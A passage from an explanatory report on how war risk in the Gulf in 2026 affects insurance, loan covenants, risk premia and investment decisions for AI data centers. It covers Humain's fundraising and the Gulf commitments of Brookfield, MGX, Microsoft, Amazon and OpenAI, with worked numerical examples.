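G42 can turn to Abu Dhabi for losses that insurers won't pay, but banks normally require a developer that borrows against a single site to insure it. In the autumn of 2026, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, was preparing to raise outside money for data centers while missiles were hitting Riyadh's airport.

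### What a loan contract requires

Suppose investors put $300 million into the hypothetical $1 billion data center described earlier, and banks lend the other $700 million. Banks usually make such a loan to a company that owns nothing else. If the company defaults, they can claim only the site and its income, so the insurance is a large part of their security.

In the loan contract, the borrower promises to hold certain kinds of insurance until it has repaid the loan. This promise, called a covenant, sets minimum coverage limits and the lowest credit rating an insurer may have. The borrower sends proof of insurance at each renewal, and the banks' adviser checks the policies. If the cover lapses, the banks can demand the whole $700 million back, even if the borrower has made every interest payment on time.

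The banks also have themselves named as loss payees, so the insurer pays them, or an account they control, instead of the owner. The owner usually gets the money for repairs after a small fire, but after a large one the banks can choose whether it goes to rebuilding or to repaying the loan. In the Gulf, where a local insurer issues the policy and passes most of the risk to foreign reinsurers, banks often want the right to collect directly from those reinsurers in case the local company fails.

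A bank has to check that it has a claim under the policy that covers what it financed. Sedat Kunt of Marsh told ENR that most construction policies cover only a data center's structure and shell, and that a separate property program covers the computers once the owner starts installing them. A bank that lent money for chips would receive nothing from such a construction policy if they burned.

Even a full payout for the building doesn't replace the tenant, whose rent repays the loan. Insurance Times (2026) cites an example from Parametrix, a company that insures against outages. A 100-megawatt data center with $144 million in annual rent could owe its tenant $24 million in credits after 45 minutes offline. Parametrix's commercial chief, Sharon Haran, said some contracts also let the tenant leave after such a failure, which he called "a death penalty to the project". Parametrix has a commercial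 interest in this warning, and a lease may excuse the owner from credits if war caused the outage. But a tenant facing a year of repairs would have good reason to leave, and the banks would then have a rebuilt data center with no income.

### When nobody sells the required cover

Suppose the banks signed before the war and required war cover for the full $1 billion. In April 2026 the owner could have bought about $100 million, by Joe Peiser's account, so it would have broken the covenant at its next renewal. Many contracts allow for this by excusing the borrower if cover is unavailable on reasonable commercial terms and the banks' adviser agrees. Otherwise the two sides have to negotiate, and there are roughly four outcomes:

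- The banks grant a waiver and accept the smaller limit, often in return for a fee, a higher interest rate or a ban on dividends.
- The sponsor, meaning the company behind the project, guarantees the uninsured part. The guarantee is worth only as much as the sponsor's own finances.
- The investors put in more equity and the loan shrinks.
- The banks refuse to lend or, if they have already lent, demand repayment.

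Banks would most likely waive the insurance requirement on an existing loan. If they demanded repayment of $700 million from a company whose only property is a working data center, they would bankrupt it and take over a building that they couldn't insure either. Before making a new loan, they have no money at risk and can refuse. A shortage of cover can therefore stop new projects while having little effect on existing ones. The fees that banks charge for waivers stay private.

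### S&P's argument about debt

*The Insurance Gap Is Reshaping Hyperscale Data Center Finance*, which S&P Global Ratings published on 8 June, according to Insurance Times, explains how missing insurance limits borrowing. It covers campuses that can be worth $20 billion to $50 billion during construction alone. Its central claim is that the insurance gap "could increasingly function as a capital-structure constraint" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Hyperscale data centres a growing but increasingly selective opportunity for re/insurers*), meaning a limit on the mix of debt and equity a company can use. Lenders ask how much they would recover after a disaster, and much of that would be insurance money, so a project with less cover can carry less debt.

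Wells explains that S&P distinguishes the probable maximum loss, which assumes that some safety measures do not fully work, from the maximum foreseeable loss, which assumes that they all fail. In *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* (Snape, 2026), Patricia Kwan of S&P said that insurers like to base limits on such estimates, but lenders often resist because they want the full value covered. The full value is hard to insure because Munich Re offers at most about $250 million for one data center project, and it takes 40 or more insurers to reach $10 billion.

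S&P's analysts describe the uninsured part as falling on two different parties. Kwan told Snape that it goes back to the sponsor or developer and affects the credit rating of the data center's debt. Captive International's *Hyperscale data centres push beyond traditional insurance limits* (2026) says the S&P report warns that the risk of very large losses is moving into the financing and that the market may underestimate it. Both accounts can be true if the sponsor pays for as long as it can and the lenders bear the rest. Amazon could pay for a destroyed site without its lenders losing money. The owner of the invented site has $300 million of equity, so the banks would bear any uninsured loss beyond that.

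S&P's argument is about the size of campuses and uses fires and storms as examples, but it applies more strongly to war in the Gulf. Kwan estimates that owners of very large campuses can insure a third to a half of the value in peacetime. By comparison, $100 million of war cover would insure only a tenth of even a modest $1 billion site.

Suppose a missile destroys that site and the banks recover $100 million from the war policy and $180 million from the land, the grid connection and whatever equipment survived. A strict bank would lend no more than the total, $280 million, and the investors would have to put up $720 million instead of $300 million. If the investors want a return of 15% and the banks charge 7%, the annual cost of financing rises:

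- before, 15% of $300 million + 7% of $700 million = $94 million;
- after, 15% of $720 million + 7% of $280 million = $127.6 million.

The increase of almost $34 million is probably an overestimate, because investors accept a lower return from a company with less debt. Many projects would still fail before facing that increase, because the sponsor doesn't have another $420 million.

Urosevic's *Data centre boom leaves hyperscalers self insuring billions, S&P says* reports that Kwan's colleague Charles-Marie Delpuech predicts one very large loss could push owners to insure risks they now keep. In the Gulf, owners did seek cover after the strikes, but insurers cut what they offered at the same time, so the extra demand did not help a bank that needed a larger policy.

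### How much extra interest covers the danger

Instead of shrinking the loan, the banks could lend the full $700 million and charge for the risk. To break even on average, they need

extra interest ≈ yearly chance of a destroying strike × share of the loan lost.

If the loan has a 2% chance of failing each year and the bank would lose 60% of it, the extra interest is 1.2 percentage points. If a bank made 100 such loans, two would fail in an average year and each would lose 60%, so the bank would lose 1.2% of all the money it had lent. At a 5% chance, the extra interest is 3 points. For a loan that would otherwise cost 7%, the exact figures are slightly higher, about 1.3 and 3.3 points, because the bank also loses interest on the loans that fail.

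The 60% loss comes from the last example, in which the banks recover $280 million of $700 million and lose $420 million. A larger war policy reduces the loss, provided the banks are the loss payees. The table assumes the banks recover the same $180 million from the site in each case.

| War cover | Banks' loss | Share of the loan lost | Extra interest at a 2% chance | Extra interest at a 5% chance |
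|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $520 million | 74% | 1.5 points | 3.7 points |
| $100 million | $420 million | 60% | 1.2 points | 3.0 points |
| $250 million | $270 million | 39% | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
| $520 million | None | 0% | None | None |

*Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, a guide from the law firm White & Case, puts the cost of loans from private credit funds at about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above ordinary bank construction debt. A war surcharge of 1.2 points is slightly less than the extra that developers already pay to borrow from these funds, while a surcharge of 3 points is well above it.

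The calculation also shows when more insurance is worth buying. If the chance of a strike is 2% a year, raising the war policy from $100 million to $250 million reduces the banks' expected loss by $3 million a year, so they could charge that much less in interest. At April's rate of 5%, the extra $150 million of cover would have cost $7.5 million, if it had been available. A borrower whose bank put the chance at 2% would therefore do better to pay the higher interest than to buy the extra cover. The two would cost the same only if the bank put the chance at 5%.

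Banks would usually charge more than the break-even amount. A 2% annual chance of loss adds up to 18% over a ten-year loan, and a 5% chance adds up to 40%. Repayments reduce the sum at risk over time, but a bank would still charge extra for its combined exposure across Gulf loans and for uncertainty in its risk estimate. If the risk is high enough, a bank that can lend elsewhere will not want the loan at any interest rate.

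### What a state guarantee changes

Now suppose that the host government promises to pay the banks' uninsured loss of $420 million. The banks lose money only if a strike destroys the site and the government then fails to pay. If they put the chance of that failure at 5%, the extra interest they need is

2% × 60% × 5% = 0.06 points.

The surcharge falls from $8.4 million a year to $420,000. If a guarantee covered half the loss, the banks would still need a little over 0.6 points.

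The government has now taken on the expected cost of $8.4 million a year. If it charges a fee of that size, the developer saves almost nothing on the average loss, although it may get a loan that banks would otherwise have refused. If the guarantee is free, taxpayers are subsidizing the data center. Governments can often carry such a risk more cheaply than a bank because they can tax and borrow after a loss. But a barrage that destroyed several guaranteed sites would probably also damage ports and oil plants, so the government would face claims just as its income fell.

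### Who has put money into Humain

The Public Investment Fund set up Humain in May 2025. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) puts the fund's size at $900 billion. As of September 2026, Humain planned to build 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and more than six by 2034. At the Abu Dhabi campus's $30 billion per gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost about $180 billion. Saudi Arabia's data centers had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021.

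State money had paid for most of Humain's growth, but by September the company was looking for other funding. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list it on stock exchanges in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Hancock reports two explanations for the change, and neither involves the war. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal pointed to the Public Investment Fund's demand that its companies draw less on state money. He said a listing would give lenders audited accounts and make Humain's debt cheaper, but if Humain listed in 2029, most of its spending would still be ahead. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates thought foreign shareholders would also help Humain keep its access to American chips.

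At the start of September, Bloomberg reported that Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from global and domestic investors. The Arabic version of that story, الاقتصادية's *هيوماين السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026), gives the fullest account of the terms, based on anonymous sources. The money, both debt and equity, would go into a fund run by BSF Capital, a Saudi investment bank. It would help pay for 250 megawatts of data centers that Humain is building with a local company, Al Moammar Information Systems, and total capacity might eventually reach a gigawatt. All three companies declined to comment.

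BSF Capital had not yet started to recruit investors and planned to do so only after Saudi Arabia's market regulator approved the fund, which could take two to three months. The story does not name any investors or give an interest rate or target return.

The $2.5 billion fund comes to $10 million per megawatt, a third of the $30 million per megawatt at the Abu Dhabi campus. The Abu Dhabi figure presumably includes chips, so the fund is probably meant for buildings and power equipment, or for only part of the cost. If half of the fund were debt, a war surcharge of 1.2 percentage points would cost $15 million a year, and a surcharge of 3 points would cost $37.5 million. If all 250 megawatts were on one site, the $100 million of war cover available in April would have insured 4% of the fund.

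Humain said its timetable was on track despite the war. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data center operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred but foreign ones were split, with some "going ahead almost as intensely as before" and others preferring to wait. This is one adviser's impression, and his firm earns fees when deals go ahead, but it is among the few direct comments on how investors in Gulf data centers reacted.

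By early December there was no known report that the fund had launched or closed. This isn't strong evidence of trouble, because three months from the first report ended only at the start of December, and the regulator's schedule could explain the lack of news.

The money Humain is known to have secured that autumn came from the state. Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain in a deal involving about $2.6 billion in cash contributions during 2026 (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026). The Public Investment Fund kept 51%. Aramco had announced the agreement in October 2025, before the war, so the purchase isn't evidence of what an investor would have paid after the strikes.

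On 8 November Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' blog post *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293.3 million is for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and up to $373.3 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve a gigawatt.

The two loans give the lender very different security. Chips lose their value within a few years and a fire can ruin them all, so a lender needs quick repayment or good insurance. A substation lasts for decades and can supply another building if a missile destroys the first one, though Iran and the Houthis have both treated energy sites as targets. At Epoch AI's costs for Abu Dhabi, 25 megawatts of chips would come to well over $293 million. Humain is probably paying for the rest itself, so it would bear the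 first part of any loss.

Nexithon Technologies writes that Aramco's stake "supplies the balance sheet" for the debt. Shareholders owe a company's debts only if they guarantee them, and neither Aramco nor the Public Investment Fund is known to have done so. Lenders may still assume that the kingdom would rescue Humain, and charge less because of it. The lender here, the National Infrastructure Fund, is a state body chaired by the economy minister. If a strike destroyed the chips and Humain couldn't pay, the state would lose money as both shareholder and lender. A private bank would want to know the insurance terms before lending, but the fund has other reasons to lend.

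Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gives a target of three gigawatts by 2030, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts that Hancock reported two months earlier. Humain may have raised its target, or the two figures may measure different things, such as the power used by the computers and the power supplied to the whole site. At $30 billion per gigawatt, three gigawatts would cost $90 billion. The Aramco cash and the two loans come to less than 4% of that, so the plan depends on investors who have not yet committed.

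### The attacks on Saudi Arabia

Humain was looking for those investors during the worst attacks on the kingdom in years. In early September the Houthis fired dozens of missiles and drones at oil and industrial sites and an air base in the south. The attacks wounded 73 people, and the targets included Aramco facilities in Najran and Abha, according to Local 10's *Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia ignite fires at oil facilities* (2026). Aramco's wealth is one reason to trust Humain's credit, but a lender counting on Aramco's support would have to allow for the risk that an attack could damage Aramco and a Humain data center at the same time.

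The attacks reached the capital in October. Strikes hit the Riyadh and Abha airports on 7 October (Arab News, *Three people killed and dozens injured in attacks*, 2026). Three days later, missiles brought down part of the roof of Terminal 3 in Riyadh, killing at least 13 people and injuring 309 (Stenlund, *Attackerna hotar Saudiarabiens ekonomi*, 2026). Another attack the next day started a fire in Terminal 4 and killed an employee. The airport stayed shut for almost two days.

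In 2025, Witkoff used a Houthi missile as his example when he explained why banks hesitated to lend for Gulf data centers. No strike on a Humain site is known, but lenders could no longer assume that Riyadh was out of range or that its defenses would stop every attack.

The attacker's identity matters for the insurance covenant. The Houthis are not a recognized government, but they govern much of northern Yemen, so an insurer could argue that their missile attacks were either terrorism or war. If a bank's covenant mentions only terrorism, the borrower might therefore comply fully and still have a policy that doesn't pay.

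The recorded financial effects are general and don't show how the attacks affected data centers in particular. Most Gulf stock markets closed lower on 11 October, the day after the Terminal 3 attack, according to 24.ae's *بعد هجوم مطار الرياض* (2026), which cites Reuters. Investors who sold Saudi shares that day may have been thinking about airlines, hotels or oil. Stenlund wrote that many executives and investors were afraid to attend a large business meeting in the kingdom a few weeks later. Sergie (2026), in *Attacks on Riyadh threaten Saudi confidence*, argued that the attacks undermined the government's message of business as usual and that the government could not stay silent for long.

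### What bond markets can and cannot show

Bond spreads put a number on the risk, so they seem to be better evidence. The spread on investment-grade Gulf bonds had returned to its pre-war level by the end of June, before Iran's July strikes on Bahrain and the autumn attacks on Saudi Arabia. Arab News' *GCC bond markets rebound in October as global yields ease* (2026) describes a recovery in the same month that missiles hit Riyadh's airport, and attributes it to lower yields around the world.

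Bond prices can rebound in this way without lenders becoming less worried. Suppose US Treasury bonds yield 4.5% and a Saudi bond yields 5.5%, a spread of one percentage point. If Treasury yields then fall to 4.2% while the attacks widen the spread to 1.2 points, the Saudi bond yields 5.4%. Its price has risen, even though investors are demanding more for the risk than before.

Credit default swaps avoid part of this problem. The buyer of a swap pays an annual fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named borrower defaults. The fee responds much less to changes in Treasury yields, so it better reflects how investors judge a government's credit. But a swap on Saudi Arabia pays out when the kingdom fails to repay its bonds, and the kingdom could lose a data center without missing a payment. A $1 billion site is worth about 0.11% of the Public Investment Fund alone.

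The same applies to credit ratings, which are agencies' opinions on whether a borrower will repay. Al-Majed (2026) argued in *Houthi strikes cause damage but Kingdom's credit standing remains*, an opinion column published in a Saudi newspaper at the end of October, that the kingdom's credit had survived the attacks. Even if that is right, the government relies largely on oil, so its ratings and spreads depend far more on oil prices, export routes and reserves than on what happens to a data center. A wider Saudi spread would still raise Humain's borrowing costs, because lenders usually charge a state-owned company at least as much as the state. That part of the increase would reflect the war in general, and Humain would pay it even on a loan for an office block.

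A fair estimate of the extra charge for the data center site would come from comparing two loans to the same developer, with the same tenant and repayment period, one signed before March 2026 and one after. The estimate would be the difference between the loans' spreads minus the change in the government's own spread. If the government's spread rose by 0.3 points and the developer's by 1.5, the extra charge for the risk to the building and its tenant would be about 1.2 points.

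Humain's agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund fall short of being such a pair. In January 2026, before the war, the two signed a framework for up to $1.2 billion to develop 250 megawatts, and the November loans turned just over half of it into contracts. However, the framework was not binding, no interest rate is known for either date, and the lender belongs to the same state as the borrower.

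## Equity investors and cloud companies: Brookfield, MGX and the American tenants

Shareholders lose their money before banks do, so the danger of a strike raises the return shareholders require by more than it raises the interest rates banks charge. After March 2026, Brookfield, MGX, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI continued with their plans in the Gulf, or at least announced no retreat. Some commentators concluded that the strikes had not deterred investors. None of the five companies is known to have published the return it expects from a data center there.

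### The return an owner needs

Suppose an investor would build a $1 billion data center in a safe country for a return of 10% a year, without borrowing. In the Gulf the same investor faces a 2% chance each year that a strike will destroy the site, with no insurance payout and nothing left to sell. To earn 10% on average, the investor needs a return R in years without a strike such that

(1 − 0.02) × (1 + R) = 1.10,

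which makes R about 12.2%. If the chance is 5%, R is about 15.8%. The site would have to earn $122 million or $158 million a year after running costs, instead of $100 million.

The calculation assumes that the chance stays the same every year, that a strike also costs the owner that year's income, and that the investor cares only about the average. Most investors dislike uncertainty and would want more. Any money they recover after a strike lowers the figure:

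| Recovered after a strike | Return needed at a 2% chance | Return needed at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.2% | 15.8% |
| Half of the investment | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| All of the investment | 10.2% | 10.5% |

At a 5% chance, full insurance would therefore be worth about 5.3 percentage points, or $53 million a year. At Aon's April rate it would have cost $50 million, but insurers were offering only a tenth of that cover.

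Borrowing increases shareholders' risk. In the earlier loan example, investors put in $300 million, borrowed $700 million and wanted a 15% return. To still expect 15%, they would need a return of 17.3% if the chance of losing everything were 2%, and 21.1% if it were 5%. A smaller strike could also wipe them out, because uninsured damage to 30% of the site would use up their $300 million.

The same reasoning applies to the price of an existing data center. If it earns $100 million a year indefinitely and has no debt, an investor who wants a 10% return would pay $1 billion for it in a safe country, $817 million at a 2% annual chance of destruction and $633 million at a 5% chance. One large private equity group told Fattah and colleagues that it was looking for Gulf data centers to buy now and sell later at higher prices. If it bought this hypothetical data center for $633 million and sold it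 once other investors put the risk at 2%, it would gain 29%, provided that no strike came first. The group said it expected demand for data centers to keep growing, so it may be betting on more tenants rather than on a lower risk of strikes.

An investor who put the chance at 5% would not start building this site, because it would cost $1 billion and be worth $633 million. But if the investor had already spent $900 million when the war began, it would clearly be worth spending the last $100 million to finish it. Companies that finished Gulf projects in 2026 may therefore have been unwilling to start new ones on the same terms.

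### What the five companies had done by December

| Plan | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brookfield and Qatar's Qai: $20 billion for AI infrastructure | December 2025 | Best-known project is in England |
| MGX: $49 billion AI fund | Closed by July 2026 | Investing; no published share for the Gulf |
| Microsoft: Saudi cloud region | Opening date first given in February 2026 | Due in November, still "coming soon" on 28 November |
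| Microsoft: at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030 | September 2026 | No breakdown known |
| Amazon: Saudi cloud region | March 2024 | Due in December |
| Amazon: up to 50 megawatts in a Saudi "AI Zone" | Around the start of September 2026 | Due by 2028 |
| OpenAI: one gigawatt at the Abu Dhabi campus | May 2025 | First 200 megawatts due by the end of the year |

Brookfield, a New York firm that manages over $1 trillion in assets, formed its venture with Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority. Brookfield (2025) said the $20 billion was for "Qatar and select international markets" but did not say how much would go to Qatar.

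Brookfield confirmed its plan for a $20bn AI venture in Qatar about three days after the drones hit Amazon, though Winston Ma wrote that it took a week. Its chief executive, Connor Teskey, told Bloomberg Television that the war would not derail the venture, according to MEXC's *Brookfield says no war impact on $20bn Qatar AI venture* (2026), dated 4 March. That was the fifth day of the war and about a month before Aon published its prices for war cover, so Teskey could hardly have known what the danger would cost to insure.

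In March, an attack on Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas export port, cut the country's capacity to export liquefied natural gas by about 17%, and repairs may take three years, according to 簡's *Brookfield卡達設辦公室 海灣基礎建設投資掀新局* (2026). Brookfield still expanded in the region. It raised about $2 billion for a Middle East private equity fund from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and others, according to Gulf Times' *Brookfield raises $2bn for Middle East fund from Saudi PIF, other investors* (2026). In October it announced an office in Doha, which La República's *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026) linked to the Qai partnership. In November it signed a memorandum with the Qatari fund to explore more investments, according to The Peninsula's *QIA, Brookfield Corporation announce initiative to explore investments in critical industries* (2026).

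The venture's best-known data center project, however, is at a power station in Yorkshire. Drax's *Enabling the UK's digital future* describes a site of more than one gigawatt that could eventually attract £20 billion of investment. The first phase, of up to 100 megawatts, still needs a tenant, planning approval and a final investment decision. Brookfield and Qai will invest £2.5 billion, according to 东方财富网's *布鲁克菲尔德与卡塔尔国家人工智能公司Qai将向Drax的数据中心投资25亿英镑* (2026), and MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) confirms that the money will come from their joint venture. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is roughly a sixth of the venture's $20 billion.

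Progress inside Qatar is harder to see. Qai is installing AI chips with the local data center company MEEZA, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal* describes another MEEZA contract, worth about $122 million, for 3.6 megawatts. In late October, specific projects, funding and a timetable were still listed among the things to watch for. The partners had planned for foreign projects from the start, so the war did not necessarily push the venture's money to England, and the $20 billion does not measure confidence in Qatar.

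MGX's fund is even weaker evidence. MGX is a two-year-old Abu Dhabi investment company backed by G42 and the state fund Mubadala, with Sheikh Tahnoun as chairman. It passed its $45 billion target for the fund and plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to 金融界's *斩获490亿美元！阿布扎比MGX打造史上最大AI基金之一，加码模型与算力投资* (2026). *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the money came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Investors outside the region were evidently willing to trust an Abu Dhabi manager with their money four months after the strikes.

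Investors in MGX's AI fund were not necessarily willing to own buildings in Abu Dhabi. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, wrote that the fund was already spending on OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centers. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes the fund's purpose as backing AI companies and lists OpenAI and Anthropic funding rounds that MGX recently joined. MGX is also building a large AI campus in France with Nvidia. If a tenth of the fund, $4.9 billion, went to Gulf data centers, it would pay for little more than one building on the Abu Dhabi campus, including its chips.

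Microsoft has made the clearest new commitment since the war began. In September it said it would spend at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030 on data centers and on undersea and overland cables for backup connections. Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, called this a vote of confidence, though tiny compared with global AI spending. The plan covers the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, according to ServerNews' *К 2030 году Microsoft инвестирует в страны Персидского залива $10 млрд* (2026). It is unclear how much of the money is new, because before the war Microsoft had announced almost $8 billion in UAE spending for 2026 to 2029.

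Microsoft's Saudi region is an older project. At the end of August the company promised to open it to customers in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026). *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company آيفينيكس, found that Microsoft's own list still marked the region "coming soon" on 28 November. It cautions that companies often update such lists only on the day of opening. All three of the region's availability zones are listed under Dammam, on the Gulf coast close to Bahrain, so one campaign could damage more than one of them, as happened to Amazon.

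Amazon is opening sites in Saudi Arabia while those in Bahrain remain closed. Its Saudi region, planned since 2024 at a cost of more than $5.3 billion, was on schedule for December, according to آيفينيكس. Amazon also promised up to 50 megawatts by 2028 in an AI Zone that it is developing with Humain. At the Abu Dhabi campus's $30 billion per gigawatt, 50 megawatts would cost about $1.5 billion, though Amazon could build less under the terms of its promise. It made the promise after Iran's July strikes on Bahrain, by which time its own buildings had been hit repeatedly. Amazon has not presented the Saudi sites as replacements for the ones it lost.

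OpenAI is supposed to be the main tenant of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. A spokesperson told Fattah and colleagues that the company was making "good progress" in the UAE and declined to say more. OpenAI had by then pulled back from other international Stargate sites.

In early November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they range from government permits to Mubadala's investments. The agreements cover the use of OpenAI's software, which can run on servers anywhere. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI therefore also has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its hosts. A company that hopes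 to raise money in the region might accept a tenancy there that it would otherwise have declined.

### Can sovereign funds absorb the danger?

In his April column, Winston Ma argued that the Gulf's plans would survive because governments see data centers as part of a national system that runs from power stations to AI models, not just as commercial property. He wrote that governments will not abandon the data centers even though the region has become more dangerous. The large sovereign funds of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE manage close to $6 trillion, and Ma argued that they can wait out a shock at which Western private equity "might flinch."

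Officials at the Miami meeting said much the same. Yasir al-Rumayyan, who runs the Public Investment Fund, said, "We measure our returns not in quarters, but in decades." Fitzgerald reports in *Iran war hangs over Saudi Arabia's FII summit in Miami* that he also called the fund's portfolio "well-diversified and structurally resilient". Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company would not be "taking it easy". The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, was gloomier and warned that the damage to supply chains was already worse than during Covid. Bill Ford of the investment firm General Atlantic made the optimistic case that a peace settlement could join the Middle East into one economic zone centered on the Gulf.

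The funds can afford the losses. The $30 billion first phase in Abu Dhabi equals 0.5% of their $6 trillion in assets. Gulf funds also kept investing, committing $53.9 billion in 108 deals in the first half of 2026, according to Zawya's *UAE’s Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026*. But that total covers two months before the war and includes investments outside the Gulf.

A patient investor still bears the expected losses from strikes. Suppose a state fund accepts a 10% return in years without a strike, and each year there is a 5% chance that a strike destroys its whole investment. Its average return is 0.95 × 1.10 − 1 = 4.5%. On $10 billion of data centers, it earns an average of $550 million a year less than it would from equally profitable sites in a safe country. The state is in effect paying the risk premium itself. It may have good reasons to do so if it wants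 an industry to replace oil, but an outsider who sees construction go ahead could easily conclude that there was no premium.

By September Ma was raising a problem that state money cannot solve. He told Fattah and colleagues that American cloud companies would probably "hedge" by spreading their capacity around the world. Without long-term commitments from them and clear US rules, he said, Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". He still held his April argument about who would pay for the buildings, but its success now depended on companies that the Gulf governments do not control.

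An empty campus can cost its owner more than a bombed one, because a tenant may be more likely to leave than a missile is to hit. Add to the 2% chance of destruction a 5% yearly chance that the tenant leaves for good and the site loses half its value. The return needed in an ordinary year rises from 12.2% to

(1.10 − 0.05 × 0.5) ÷ 0.93 − 1 = 15.6%.

An insurance policy against war would not pay for the empty servers unless a strike had damaged them.

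### Did the strikes fail?

In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research institute, argues that Iran meant to make global capital nervous and that "it did not work". He reasons that the Gulf still has state capital, cheap energy and a location near large markets after the drone strikes. A round trip for data between the Gulf and users in South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast.

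Location is the weakest of the three advantages, since a company that wants to serve Mumbai quickly could build in India. To attract that company, the Gulf depends on its cheap power and its money. Soliman himself warns that a campaign against power plants could take away the energy advantage.

He also argues from history that threatened countries tend to invest more in strategic industries, citing Ukraine's arms makers, South Korea's heavy industry and Taiwan's chip factories. In each case, the government or local companies had strong reasons to build at home, and Ukraine's arms makers even gained customers from the war. But an American cloud company with sites on several continents can build its next data center elsewhere. His examples therefore support his prediction about Gulf governments better than they support any prediction about Microsoft or OpenAI.

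Soliman reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and that defenses stopped about 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones. He concludes that defending data centers is "eminently feasible", but 403 weapons still got through. If each drone has a 5% chance of reaching its target, 20 drones sent at one data center have a 64% chance of hitting it at least once. This assumes the drones' chances are independent, and defenders who concentrate on one site might do better. Official damage reports may also mislead investors. DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) says the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities had repeatedly played down the effects of drone strikes.

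Soliman concedes that the tenants answer to shareholders, tolerate less risk than governments do, and had in some cases chosen to wait. He expected projects to speed up again once companies could see how the war would end. In June he told DW that "the political risk profile has changed" but the fundamentals had not. His view is compatible with a higher risk premium, since a change in the risk profile would produce one.

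Sebastian Sons of the German research institute CARPO told DW that the conflict would seriously damage the UAE's prospects only if it lasted a long time and the country failed to adapt. Iran's July strikes on Bahrain and the fighting in September brought the first condition closer.

### Going ahead, waiting and calling off

Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors said foreign investors were split between going ahead and waiting. Either choice can be sensible, even for investors who agree about the danger. Suppose a $1 billion site would earn $160 million a year, just enough to justify a 5% chance of destruction. Within a year, investors will learn whether the true chance is 1%, because the war has ended, or 9%, because it has not. Both outcomes are equally likely. The finished site is worth $1.44 billion in the first case and $766 million in the second.

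- Building now is worth $103 million on average: half of a $440 million gain minus half of a $234 million loss.
- Waiting a year, and building only if the war has ended, is worth $200 million today.

The investor does better to wait, even though the project looks profitable now, unless waiting would mean losing the tenant, the chips or the power connection. A local developer that has already signed a lease might therefore go ahead while a foreign fund that could invest in projects in Texas and Norway waits.

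Some of the hesitation was about travel. At the time of the Miami meeting, organizers were canceling or postponing investment conferences in the Gulf, and fund managers there found Western bankers less willing to visit, according to a Semafor column. The column adds that deals continued and that Wall Street still wanted Gulf money but preferred to do business from Miami.

DW reports that the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz also held up deliveries of hardware, which delays developers whatever return their investors demand. DW mentions that a planned $1 billion data center in Kenya was called off in May, but gives no reason, and Kenya is far from the fighting. The UAE's reported plan to spread the later phases of its campus over several sites is better evidence that the danger changed a decision, though the investment would stay in the country.

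### The terms behind an announcement

A private fund, an asset manager and a state fund could announce identical $1 billion data centers in similar press releases, even though a different party bears the risk of a strike in each deal. The private fund may have negotiated a rent that will bring it 15.8%, in which case the tenant pays for the risk. The asset manager may have settled for about 10% because the host government has promised to repay its investment after a strike, which leaves the risk with the government. The state fund may be getting 10% with no promise at all, and so bears the risk itself.

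Soliman writes that in many of these agreements the Gulf state supplies the project capital, which greatly reduces the risk to the American company. If so, a hyperscaler's decision to stay may reveal little about how dangerous it thinks the region is. A tenant that rents a hall for $100 million a year and can leave after a strike risks its own servers and some disruption. If it has instead promised to pay for 15 years whatever happens, up to $1.5 billion of its money is exposed to the same danger as the owner's. The leases for the Abu Dhabi campus are not public.

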